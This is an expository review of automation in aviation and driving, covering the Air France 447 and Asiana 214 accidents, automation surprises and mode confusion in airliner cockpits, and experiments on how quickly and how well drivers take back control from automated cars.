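On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report of the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night when the captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 universal time, leaving two co-pilots in charge.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers no longer had reliable readings. One co-pilot took the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected the roll while pulling the nose up.

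Eleven seconds later, the other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute and losing speed, while the flying pilot's corrections rolled it from side to side. His colleague told him to go back down, and he partly reduced the climb.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilot at the controls applied high thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then started to fall.

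The captain returned at about 2:11:42, roughly a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. The aircraft was back at 35,000 feet but descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. The stall warning, which had sounded for 54 seconds, stopped at about this time because the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

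All three losses may have played a part. The pilot at the controls had to take over without a reliable speed reading, and he did not hold the pitch and thrust that had kept the aircraft level a moment earlier. Holding them would probably have kept it safe for the less than a minute that the probes took to clear. He also rolled the aircraft from side to side, which resembles the overcorrection Bainbridge described. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the thin air makes an aircraft respond differently, so they may never have had this skill.

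The crew's failure to diagnose the problem lasted longest. They recognised at once that the speeds were wrong, but did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They then failed to connect the warning, the high nose and the rapid descent with a stall. Diagnosis was hardest for the captain, who had not seen how the problem began.

One accident cannot show how much being out of the loop contributed. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise on the same type of aircraft and kept control, although they too had been monitoring an autopilot. The accident also involved startling warnings, confusing displays and poor coordination between the pilots. It does show how little time an operator may have to work out what is happening. This crew was in a stall about a minute after taking over, whereas the plant operators Bainbridge described gave themselves at least fifteen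 minutes before touching the controls.

### Does taking control from time to time help?

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that was impossible, they needed practice on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted operators to practise general strategies for solving problems. She thought it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence for problems the instructions didn't cover.

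Later studies partly support her. The National Academies report that alternating between manual and automated control has reduced workload, improved performance and helped people retain skills. The flight-simulator experiment on monitoring also found that ten minutes of manual work can make people better at catching the automation's next failures.

Periods of manual control seem to do less for an operator's knowledge of what the process is doing now. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people ran a control task while watching a gauge. The experimenters varied how much the automation did and what share of the time it was on, from none to all of it. The share of time strongly affected workload and performance on the gauge task, but it had little effect on situation awareness or performance on the main task, which depended more on what the automation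 did while it was on. This makes sense, because a person who controlled a process an hour ago is more likely to remember how it behaves but can't tell from that what it is doing now.

Manual periods are also hard to time. A system could hand work back when operators seem to be losing focus on the task, but it would need a reliable way to detect this. Griffiths and colleagues asked their participants every three minutes about workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. People were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they felt busier or more tired than they usually did, and giving them extra work then might make things worse. Several patterns from the group's earlier experiment also failed to reappear, so these reports are not yet a reliable basis for deciding when to hand work back.

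It also matters which skills people practise. A pilot can switch off the autopilot and still follow the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. This exercises hand-flying skills, which were still fairly good among Casner's pilots, but the computer still works out where the aircraft should go. To practise the skills those pilots had lost, a crew would sometimes have to turn off the guidance as well and keep track of the flight themselves, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than with passengers on board. Bainbridge expected such training to cost more as automation improved, because operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice from their ordinary work.

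## Why does automation surprise trained pilots?

Automation can surprise its operator even when every part of it is working. An automation surprise happens when the machine does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Experienced airline pilots have these surprises too, usually without harm.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give an example from the Boeing 737-300. A crew had programmed a cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not correct the entry in the flight management system. At the point where the programmed descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level. By the time they worked out why, it had slowed from 280 knots to 190. They then started the descent, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to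 the planned path. The descent set off an alert at air traffic control, and the aircraft reached its maximum speed.

### How a surprise arises

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) traces surprises to a mismatch between what the crew think the automation is set up to do and its actual setup. A wrong input can cause the mismatch, and so can a mode change that nobody commanded. The crew could in principle spot it on the displays, but they usually notice only when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

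Automation is most likely to surprise pilots when it acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the pilots have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The pilots then lack mode awareness, which means knowing what the automation is doing in its current mode and what it will do next.

If a pilot of a 737-300 asks for too steep a climb and the speed moves too far from its target, the automation switches by itself from the mode that holds a set rate of climb to one that protects the speed. The rate of climb can then change sharply even though neither pilot has touched anything.

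Few pilots could know all the rules behind mode changes. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes a NASA study that counted 289 rules for changes between the vertical modes of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. The pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them.

A knob or lever can have different effects in different modes, and Aviation Today's *The Role of Moded Input Devices in Airliner Accidents* points out that nothing on the control shows which effect it will have. Any indication is elsewhere in the cockpit. On early Airbus A320s, the same knob set either the angle or the rate of descent. In 1992 an A320 descended much too fast and hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One likely explanation is that the crew wanted a descent of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute, and entered "33" in the mode where it meant 3,300 feet a minute.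 Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes the investigators' conclusion that the crew believed the autopilot was in a different vertical mode.

Sometimes the autopilot does not make the mode change that pilots expect. In 1983 Korean Air Lines Flight 007 strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down. The crew had probably selected the mode that follows the programmed track, but the autopilot would switch to it only within 7.5 nautical miles of that track, and the aircraft never got that close. Aviation Today suggests the crew never realised this.

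Pilots' own reports support the claim that they tend to notice late. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a year of reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary US incident-reporting scheme, and found 234 automation surprises. In 149 of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. In only 10, the surprise was an unexpected mode change itself. However, pilots are more likely to report an event that took them off course, so these reports probably leave out many cases that crews caught early.

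### What pilots did not know about their own aircraft

In the late 1980s, Earl Wiener asked Boeing 757 pilots whether the automation still surprised them. About 55 percent of those with more than a year on the aircraft said it did. To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied.

Forty-five percent of these pilots agreed that the flight management system had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots often complained about how the computer controlled climbs and descents. In 25 reports, they wrote that they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not anticipate what it would do to stay on that path. Another 28 reports were about mode changes that nobody had commanded. Because 85 percent of the pilots did not reply, the survey is better evidence of what kinds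 of surprise occur than of how common they are.

Sarter and Woods then built the reported problems into a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty pilots flew it one at a time, with an instructor as the other pilot. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on it. Routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern, gave trouble to fewer than six of the 20. Unusual situations went much worse:

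| What the pilots had to do | How many of the 20 could do it |
|---|---|
| Say at once how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 |
| Predict both of the main autothrottle indications during take-off | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |

The take-off question shows how a gap in knowledge could lead a pilot to abandon a take-off without disconnecting the autothrottle. Below 64 knots, the autthrottle would then push the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulled them back. Sixteen pilots described pulling back the levers, reversing the engines and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Three of them remembered when asked directly. Some pilots could describe how the autothrottle behaves in a normal take-off but could not apply this to an abandoned one.

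Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode that would follow a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But five of the experienced pilots engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. One participant said afterwards that they had been unaware of this gap in their knowledge.

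These failure rates do not apply to ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods chose events that were likely to expose gaps in pilots' knowledge. Some results also rest on what pilots said they would do. Two insisted that they would have held the thrust levers back by hand, and they may have been right. Still, the gaps were real, and a pilot can fly for years without meeting a situation that reveals them.

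Sarter and Woods later collected accounts of surprises from pilots of the A320, whose automation had more authority and acted more independently than the 737-300's, and ran a full simulation on that aircraft. Pilots still made mode errors. They also had more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something they didn't want. Many problems on the 737-300 began with a pilot's instruction, but as automation does more without being told, pilots have to notice actions they didn't start.

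### Where pilots look

A pilot who knows the rules must still notice that the mode has changed. Airliners show the current modes as short abbreviations in a strip, usually at the top of the primary flight display, the screen that shows the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude. When a mode changes, a green box appears around the new one for a few seconds.

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois to find out whether pilots look at this strip. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, ten captains and ten first officers, flew a simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment tracked their eyes. During the hour-long flight, they had to handle a change of runway, new altitude limits and turns away from the programmed route. Three times, the experimenters put a false mode on the display to see whether the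 pilot would notice. A test after the flight measured how well each pilot understood the automation.

The pilots spent far more time looking at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, than at the mode indications. They often did not check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and they often missed changes the automation made by itself. Some pilots looked at a new mode without working out what it would do to the aircraft.

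Mumaw had expected monitoring to depend on knowledge, because a pilot who knows that a mode is about to change has a reason to look. In *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) later described monitoring as making sense of the situation rather than scanning the instruments. The timing of a pilot's looks also matters. Mumaw and Billman note that the share of time a pilot spends looking at each instrument cannot show whether the pilot looked at the autothrottle mode just after the autothrottle stopped controlling the speed.

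In a 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans cites, researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed every change in the normal way, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

Writers on this problem often repeat that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode changes. Rosenkrans takes the figure from a 2004 conference paper on cockpit design by Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw of Boeing, who attribute it only to "Boeing research". They may have meant the 747-400 experiment, since Mumaw worked on both, but the quoted passage does not identify the pilots, the number of mode changes or what counted as detecting one. The definition of detection could change the figure a good deal, because a pilot may recognise a mode change from the aircraft's behaviour without looking at the strip, or look straight at the strip and take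 nothing in. The range is plausible, but it is a company's unpublished estimate, not an established rate.

### A level-off that disappears

Some surprises can be predicted from an aircraft's design before anyone flies it. An example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew was climbing to 5,000 feet with altitude capture armed, so the autopilot would level off there. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched to capture and began to level off. At almost the same moment, the captain turned the wheel that sets the rate of climb. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm."

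It had armed, but turning the wheel during capture cancelled the level-off. Slightly simplified, the autopilot and the captain's probable idea of it looked like this:

```
THE MACHINE

CLIMB,            near 5,000            at 5,000
capture armed  --------------> CAPTURE ----------> HOLD 5,000
  ^      |                        |
  |______|                        | turn the wheel
  turn the wheel                  v
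  (new rate only)              CLIMB, capture not armed
                               (no level-off)

THE PILOT'S MODEL

CLIMBING,                      at 5,000
will level off  ------------------------------> LEVEL AT 5,000
  ^      |
  |______|
  turn the wheel
  (new rate only)
```

The pilot's model is simpler because it treats the armed climb and the capture as one state. On most flights it works perfectly well. The trouble appears when both models receive the same events in the same order:

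| Event | State of the machine | State in the pilot's model | Will the aircraft level off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb begins | Climb, capture armed | Climbing, will level off | Yes in both |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Capture | Climbing, will level off | Yes in both |
| Pilot turns the wheel | Climb, capture not armed | Climbing, will level off | No in the machine, yes in the pilot's model |

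In 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. The analyst writes down every state of the machine and every event that moves it from one state to another, then does the same for the pilot's model, using only what the displays and training provide. The analyst also groups the machine's states by the differences that matter for the pilot's task, which here means whether or not the aircraft will level off. Starting from a matching pair of states, the analyst applies every possible event to both models and follows every pair that results. The interface and training are adequate if the pilot can always tell which group the machine's current state belongs to, and which group its state will belong to after the next event.

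A pilot's model of the machine can fail in three ways. In an error state, the model is wrong about something that matters, as in the last row of the table. In a blocking state, the model leaves out an input that the machine would respond to. For example, seven of the 20 pilots in the 737-300 simulator did not know how to leave the approach mode. In an augmenting state, the model includes a response that the machine will not make. Six of the 20 wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would switch the mode off.

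By the same test, a display or manual can treat two machine states as one only if they are alike in every way that matters to the task and remain so after any sequence of later events. The armed climb and the capture both lead to a level-off if the pilot does nothing. But turning the wheel is harmless during the armed climb and cancels the level-off during the capture, so the pilot must be able to tell them apart.

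A real autopilot has too many combinations to check by hand, so researchers use software to search them. Rosenkrans describes a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins that searched a simplified model of a regional jet's autopilot. They found hidden modes, pilot inputs that had no effect, and unexpected ways of entering and leaving modes.

Passing the test is a minimum requirement for a design. It shows that the information a pilot needs is available, but it assumes that the pilot sees it, remembers the rule and has time to use both. The mode display in the simulator changed when capture began, so a captain who knew about the wheel would have had an adequate model, but almost no time to read the display before his hand moved.

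### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco in clear weather. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew were judging the descent by eye. The captain at the controls was new to the 777. An instructor sat beside him, and a third pilot watched from behind.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft was too high, and the captain selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude selected on the panel. The crew had already selected 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below that, so the autopilot started a climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

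In flight level change mode, pulling back the levers by hand switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control the speed. The autothrottle was still on, and the captain assumed it would keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. The display showed HOLD, but none of the three pilots mentioned it.

With the engines at idle, the aircraft slowed to its target speed of 137 knots at about 500 feet and kept slowing, eventually to about 103 knots. The crew realised at around 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet. The aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

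The 777's autothrottle could be on without protecting the speed, but the captain's model had only two states: on, with the speed protected, and off. Most of what he knew about the 777 would have supported this simpler model, because in most modes, though not in HOLD, an inactive autothrottle activates by itself if the speed falls too low. The autothrottle would, however, have left HOLD and controlled the speed again if both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time.

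The NTSB included the captain's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" in the probable cause. Contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and their inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. But the mode error does not explain the whole accident. The main display showed the speed throughout, and it was below the target for about the last half-minute. The pilots in the 747-400 experiment neglected the mode display but watched their speed, whereas this crew missed both. The NTSB also blamed fatigue, the captain's poor training in visual approaches and the instructor's supervision. On the Asiana flight, the automation stopped controlling airspeed with only a change of text on a screen, whereas on Air France 447 it disconnected with a warning.

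### How often it happens

In an Australian government survey of 1,268 pilots, published in 1999, 61 percent agreed that the automation still did things that took them by surprise, and 73 percent said they had accidentally selected a wrong mode. These figures don't measure how often either happened.

The best estimate of how often automation surprises pilots comes from *Automation surprise* (2017), in which Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots. They estimated that each pilot was surprised about three times a year, or roughly once every hundred flights, since the typical respondent flew 28 flights a month. Fewer than one in ten of these surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or altitude, and only one pilot reported damage. De Boer and Hurts estimated that every one to three years, each pilot would have a surprise serious enough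 to report.

These are recollections from volunteers, who may have been more interested in the subject than other pilots. A similar survey of 145 pilots by the researcher Joris Field found about two cases of mode confusion per pilot a year, according to Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, an article on an aviation news site. The two surveys asked about slightly different things, but both found that an individual pilot meets such events a few times a year.

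Of the 234 incident reports of automation surprises in Trippe and Mauro, 55 percent involved arrival and approach and only 13 percent involved cruise, although airliners spend much longer cruising. In the 213 cases with a clear trigger, 66 percent began with a pilot's mistake in operating the automation, and in about half of those the pilot was trying to follow an air traffic control instruction. New instructions are common near an airport, and each one may require several changes to the automation when the crew has least time to check them.

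The 234 surprises came from a pool of 558 reports, but that 42 percent share does not measure how often surprises occur in ordinary flying. Trippe and Mauro had searched for reports that mentioned automation, and nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. Controllers noticed the problem before the pilots, or at the same time, in 20 percent of the incident reports but in none of the Dutch cases. Incident reports probably contain more of the large deviations that a controller can see.

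Accident reviews select their cases even more heavily. Avi-Go reports that a 2013 review for the FAA found automation-related surprise in 23 percent of accidents and 45 percent of incidents. The reviewers examined 26 accidents and 20 major incidents, so these percentages represent six accidents and nine incidents. They chose events that involved control of the flight path, so the figures don't show how common such surprise is across all accidents.

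These numbers are getting old, but the equipment has not changed much since. Mumaw wrote in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (2021) that the interfaces on the most recent jets had changed little and that mode confusion was still contributing to safety events. He blamed costs, including those of retraining pilots and certifying a new design. Airlines also want pilots to move between versions of an aircraft without requalifying, which discourages manufacturers from changing the cockpit.

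### Is "mode confusion" an explanation?

In 2004 the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" relabel an error without explaining it. The same objection applies to "mode confusion". If investigators say that a pilot pressed the wrong button because of mode confusion, and their only evidence of confusion is that the pilot pressed the wrong button, they haven't explained the error and may have blamed the pilot for a problem in the design.

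De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations for automation surprises. The first is mainly that people trust the automation too much and don't pay attention, and the second is that they are trying to make sense of a complex system with incomplete knowledge. The 180 pilots who described their latest surprise could name more than one cause. They cited too much trust 38 times (about 21 percent of the pilots) and a lack of situation awareness 25 times (about 14 percent). Nineteen percent, apparently also of the pilots, cited a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the second explanation fits better.

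De Boer and Dekker's evidence is weaker than it looks. Pilots mentioned too much trust about as often as a lack of knowledge. By far the most common answer, at 63 percent, was that the system had malfunctioned. De Boer and Dekker counted this as a lack of understanding because aircraft systems rarely break. They may be right, but their reasoning assumes much of what the survey was supposed to show. Pilots are also bad at reporting their own inattention, and they can describe only the surprises they noticed.

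Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the general objection in 2008, arguing that researchers can measure situation awareness and complacency separately from the errors these concepts are supposed to explain, and can use them to predict performance. The case for mode confusion is at least as good. Sarter and Woods asked pilots what the automation would do before it did it, so their evidence of a false belief did not depend on a later mistake. The altitude capture diagram goes further by showing exactly which input will mislead anyone who holds the simpler model.

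Woods and Sarter also treat a surprise as a breakdown in coordination between pilot and machine, rather than blaming either the pilot or "over-automation". Investigators therefore have to establish what the machine was doing, what the crew believed and what the displays showed. After Asiana 214, the NTSB could do this because all three pilots survived and could describe what they had expected the autothrottle to do. When a crew dies, the flight recorder still shows which mode the aircraft was in, but investigators have to infer the crew's beliefs from what they did and said.

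## How fast and how well can a driver take back control?

A driver who has to take over usually has much less time than a pilot. The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the crash, whereas a car on a motorway can reach a stopped vehicle in a few seconds. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how quickly drivers resume control from automation. Speed is the easiest thing to measure, but drivers who take over quickly may still handle the situation badly.

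### The steps of a takeover

Suppose that a driver is reading on a tablet when a Level 3 car meets a situation it can't handle and issues a takeover request. The driver has to:

1. notice the signal and recognise what it means;
2. look up at the road;
3. put down the tablet, and move hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals;
4. understand the scene, including what is in the next lane and how fast it is moving;
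5. act, by braking or steering;
6. stabilise the car, so that it holds a steady path and speed again.

The steps in taking back control overlap, and a driver can have both hands on the wheel well before understanding the scene. In experiments with short warnings, drivers typically look at the road within about a second and touch the wheel within about two. To choose between braking and changing lanes, they also need to check the mirrors and the blind spot for what is behind and beside them.

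The usual measure is takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, defines it as the interval between the request to take control and the driver's first conscious input. It doesn't cover how well the driver controls the car after that, so a driver can have a short takeover time and still skid.

### Warnings of five and seven seconds

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, tested how much warning a distracted driver needs. In a BMW simulator, 32 company employees travelled at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while doing a visual search task on a screen. The experimenters told them the driving system was flawless and they didn't need to monitor it unless it asked them to take over.

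After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved and revealed a crash blocking the lane, and the car signalled the driver to take over. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the crash, and the other half had seven. The next lane was empty, so they could stop or steer around it. A second group met the same crash while driving by hand, with no warning sound.

| | Five seconds | Seven seconds |
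|---|---|---|
| Average time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Average time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration, after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Acceleration here includes braking and swerving, so a high figure means a violent manoeuvre that brings the tyres closer to losing their grip.

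Drivers given seven seconds' warning started braking about a second later than those given five, so they used roughly half of the extra two seconds to decide and the rest to manoeuvre. The drivers given five seconds generally reacted worse. They checked their mirrors and blind spots less, and two of them swerved on to the hard shoulder. Even with seven seconds, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The missed checks caused no collisions because the experimenters had left the lane empty.

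Late reactions do not fully explain the rough driving. Drivers who had been using automation and got a seven-second warning still had almost four seconds left when they first braked, about as long as manual drivers had in the five-second version. Yet they manoeuvred about twice as hard. Gold and colleagues concluded that two extra seconds could not fully make up for the drivers having to get their bearings.

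Each group had only 5 to 15 drivers after exclusions, and the difference in acceleration between the two warning times was not statistically significant. The experiment's evidence that automation makes the next manoeuvre rougher is stronger than its evidence on how much two extra seconds of warning help.

### What makes drivers slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, with condition averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers in the slowest condition had a 60-second countdown.

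To find out what caused the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, rather than less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, rather than not | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task hands-free, rather than no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request, rather than none | −0.58 s |
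| Sound or vibration, rather than a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, rather than an empty road | +0.49 s |

The last three comparisons rest on five or fewer studies each. A handheld device probably slows drivers so much because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and understanding the request. Age made no consistent difference, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may react more slowly but take over promptly out of caution.

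The effect of available time matters most for interpreting the average. Drivers who have more time to take over take longer to do so, because they use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their position. The 2.72-second average therefore depends partly on how urgent the experimenters made their scenarios, and isn't a fixed human limit. A short takeover time isn't necessarily good, since the driver may have had no time to look.

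Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-urgent takeovers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator either monitored the car or read a newspaper, then took over when prompted. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Drivers who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more.

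The slowest driver might have taken back control in much less than 25.7 seconds in an emergency. But drivers don't need to rush when the car is about to leave the motorway, and ten seconds for a routine handover would be too short for some of these people. Eriksson and Stanton argued that manufacturers should design for the differences between drivers instead of for the mean or median.

### How far the car travels

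A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 90 metres in three seconds and 210 metres in seven. Suppose a lorry has stopped 210 metres ahead when the car issues its takeover request, and the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes. A driver who brakes after *t* seconds has 30 × (7 − *t*) metres left. Stopping from speed *v* in distance *d* requires a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, which here is 15/(7 − *t*) metres per second squared.

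| Driver starts braking after | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 120 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 5 seconds | 60 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 6 seconds | 30 m | 15 m/s² |

An ordinary car on a dry road can brake at roughly 8 to 10 m/s². A driver who brakes after three seconds can stop firmly but safely, while one who brakes after five needs an emergency stop. After six seconds, braking alone can't prevent a collision, so the driver has to steer round the lorry without time to check the next lane.

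An average takeover time doesn't show these slower drivers. Suppose that takeover times average three seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that they follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 41 percent of takeovers would take longer than three seconds, 9 percent longer than five and 2 percent longer than seven. With a seven-second warning, the average driver would have four seconds to spare, but in the slowest 2 percent of takeovers the car would reach the lorry before the driver did anything.

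The real proportions depend on the situation, because people hurry when they see danger. But Zhang and colleagues found that in conditions where drivers took longer on average, their times also varied much more. They warned that accidents come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their averages could not establish a safe warning time. The averages also excluded drivers who never responded.

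Some experiments published in 2025 gave drivers longer warnings. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a countdown gave 37 drivers 4, 8 or 12 seconds' warning, and they took over by pressing a button on the wheel. *Highly automated driving* (2025) gave 8 seconds to drivers who might be reading text on a side screen. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 120 metres in 4 seconds and 360 metres in 12.

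*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) let some participants sleep. The seat reclined to 45 degrees while the car drove, then returned upright for the takeover request. The driver had 30 seconds to take over before the car came to a standstill, with a warning tone every five seconds that became continuous near the end. At motorway speed, a car travels 900 metres in 30 seconds, so one that lets its driver sleep would have to detect most problems nearly a kilometre ahead or stop safely by itself.

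### When the car gives no signal

Without a takeover request, the driver has to work out from the road or the car's movement that something is wrong and when to act. This can happen when the automation breaks down without warning, which researchers call a silent failure, or when it works as designed but meets something it can't handle, such as an object its sensors don't detect. The manual may describe this limitation, but the driver gets no signal when it occurs.

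The difference of 0.58 seconds in the meta-analysis probably understates how much a request helps, because it includes only drivers who responded, and some of those without a request may not have responded at all. Level 2 drivers responded faster on average than drivers at Level 3 and above, in 2.14 seconds against 2.80. But the Level 3 experiments tended to allow more time and give drivers other things to do, so this does not show that Level 2 drivers are safer.

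After a silent failure, the time a driver has to take over depends on what the car does next. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020) graded steering failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. For example, a car drifting sideways at half a metre per second will cross a line one metre away in two seconds, and the driver must first notice the drift. The experimenters used a wide range of failures because drivers who face the same few repeatedly may learn how to respond to them.

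Drivers may also see a hazard in time but act on it late. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), people in a simulator met hazards such as a pedestrian by the road. They made their first relevant manoeuvre later with Level 2 automation on than when driving by hand, and came closer in time to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard became urgent, whereas drivers using automation tended to wait and react. One measure of how soon they looked at a hazard also differed, but according to the paper this isolated result may be a fluke.

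### Looking without expecting to act

The clearest evidence that watching the road is not enough comes from a test-track study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). In it, 106 Volvo employees supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle in front then swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the road.

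In the first experiment, the 30 drivers got only brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. More than a third of them looked away from the road, or closed their eyes, for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the hazard appeared. The car braked by itself, so nobody crashed.

The next two experiments, with 76 drivers, tested ways to fix this. Drivers received written instructions or classroom training about their role and the car's limitations, and warnings if they looked away too much. Some also had to keep their hands on the wheel. This time the car neither braked for the object nor warned of it, and 21 drivers (28 percent) hit it.

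In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the recordings of these 76 drivers. The object was briefly visible about 11 seconds before impact, then the vehicle in front hid it again until about three seconds before. All but one driver kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, but some of those who crashed never touched the wheel.

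Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference. Among drivers with the classroom training, nine of the 30 who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't have to. The two groups also started steering at about the same time. The requirement might still help in other emergencies, such as a sudden swerve, or keep people from picking up a phone.

Expectations made more difference. Of the 46 drivers who said afterwards that they had highly trusted the car to deal with the object, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. Drivers in both groups first showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. But the low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before it (about 37 metres at 70 km/h), and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before (about 21 metres).

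A person driving by hand who sees an obstacle knows that nobody else will steer, but a supervisor who believes the car will steer has a reason to wait and may recognise the mistake only when it is too late to act. The resulting crash is an automation surprise, because the car did not do what the driver expected. Victor and colleagues report that one driver who crashed had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag".

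The link between trust and crashing doesn't prove that trust caused the crashes. Drivers rated their trust after the event, and those who had done nothing may have explained their inaction to themselves by saying they trusted the car. But the crash rate doesn't depend on these ratings. More than a quarter of drivers who had learned about the car's limitations and were looking ahead still failed to avoid the object.

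### In, on and out of the loop

This result complicates the idea of a driver who is "in the loop", a term researchers had used inconsistently. Some meant that the driver was steering, and others that the driver was paying attention. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2019), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, a group from universities, research institutes and carmakers, proposed a definition that separates the two:

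| State | Physically controlling the car? | Monitoring the driving situation? |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes | Yes |
| On the loop | No | Yes |
| Out of the loop | Yes or no | No |

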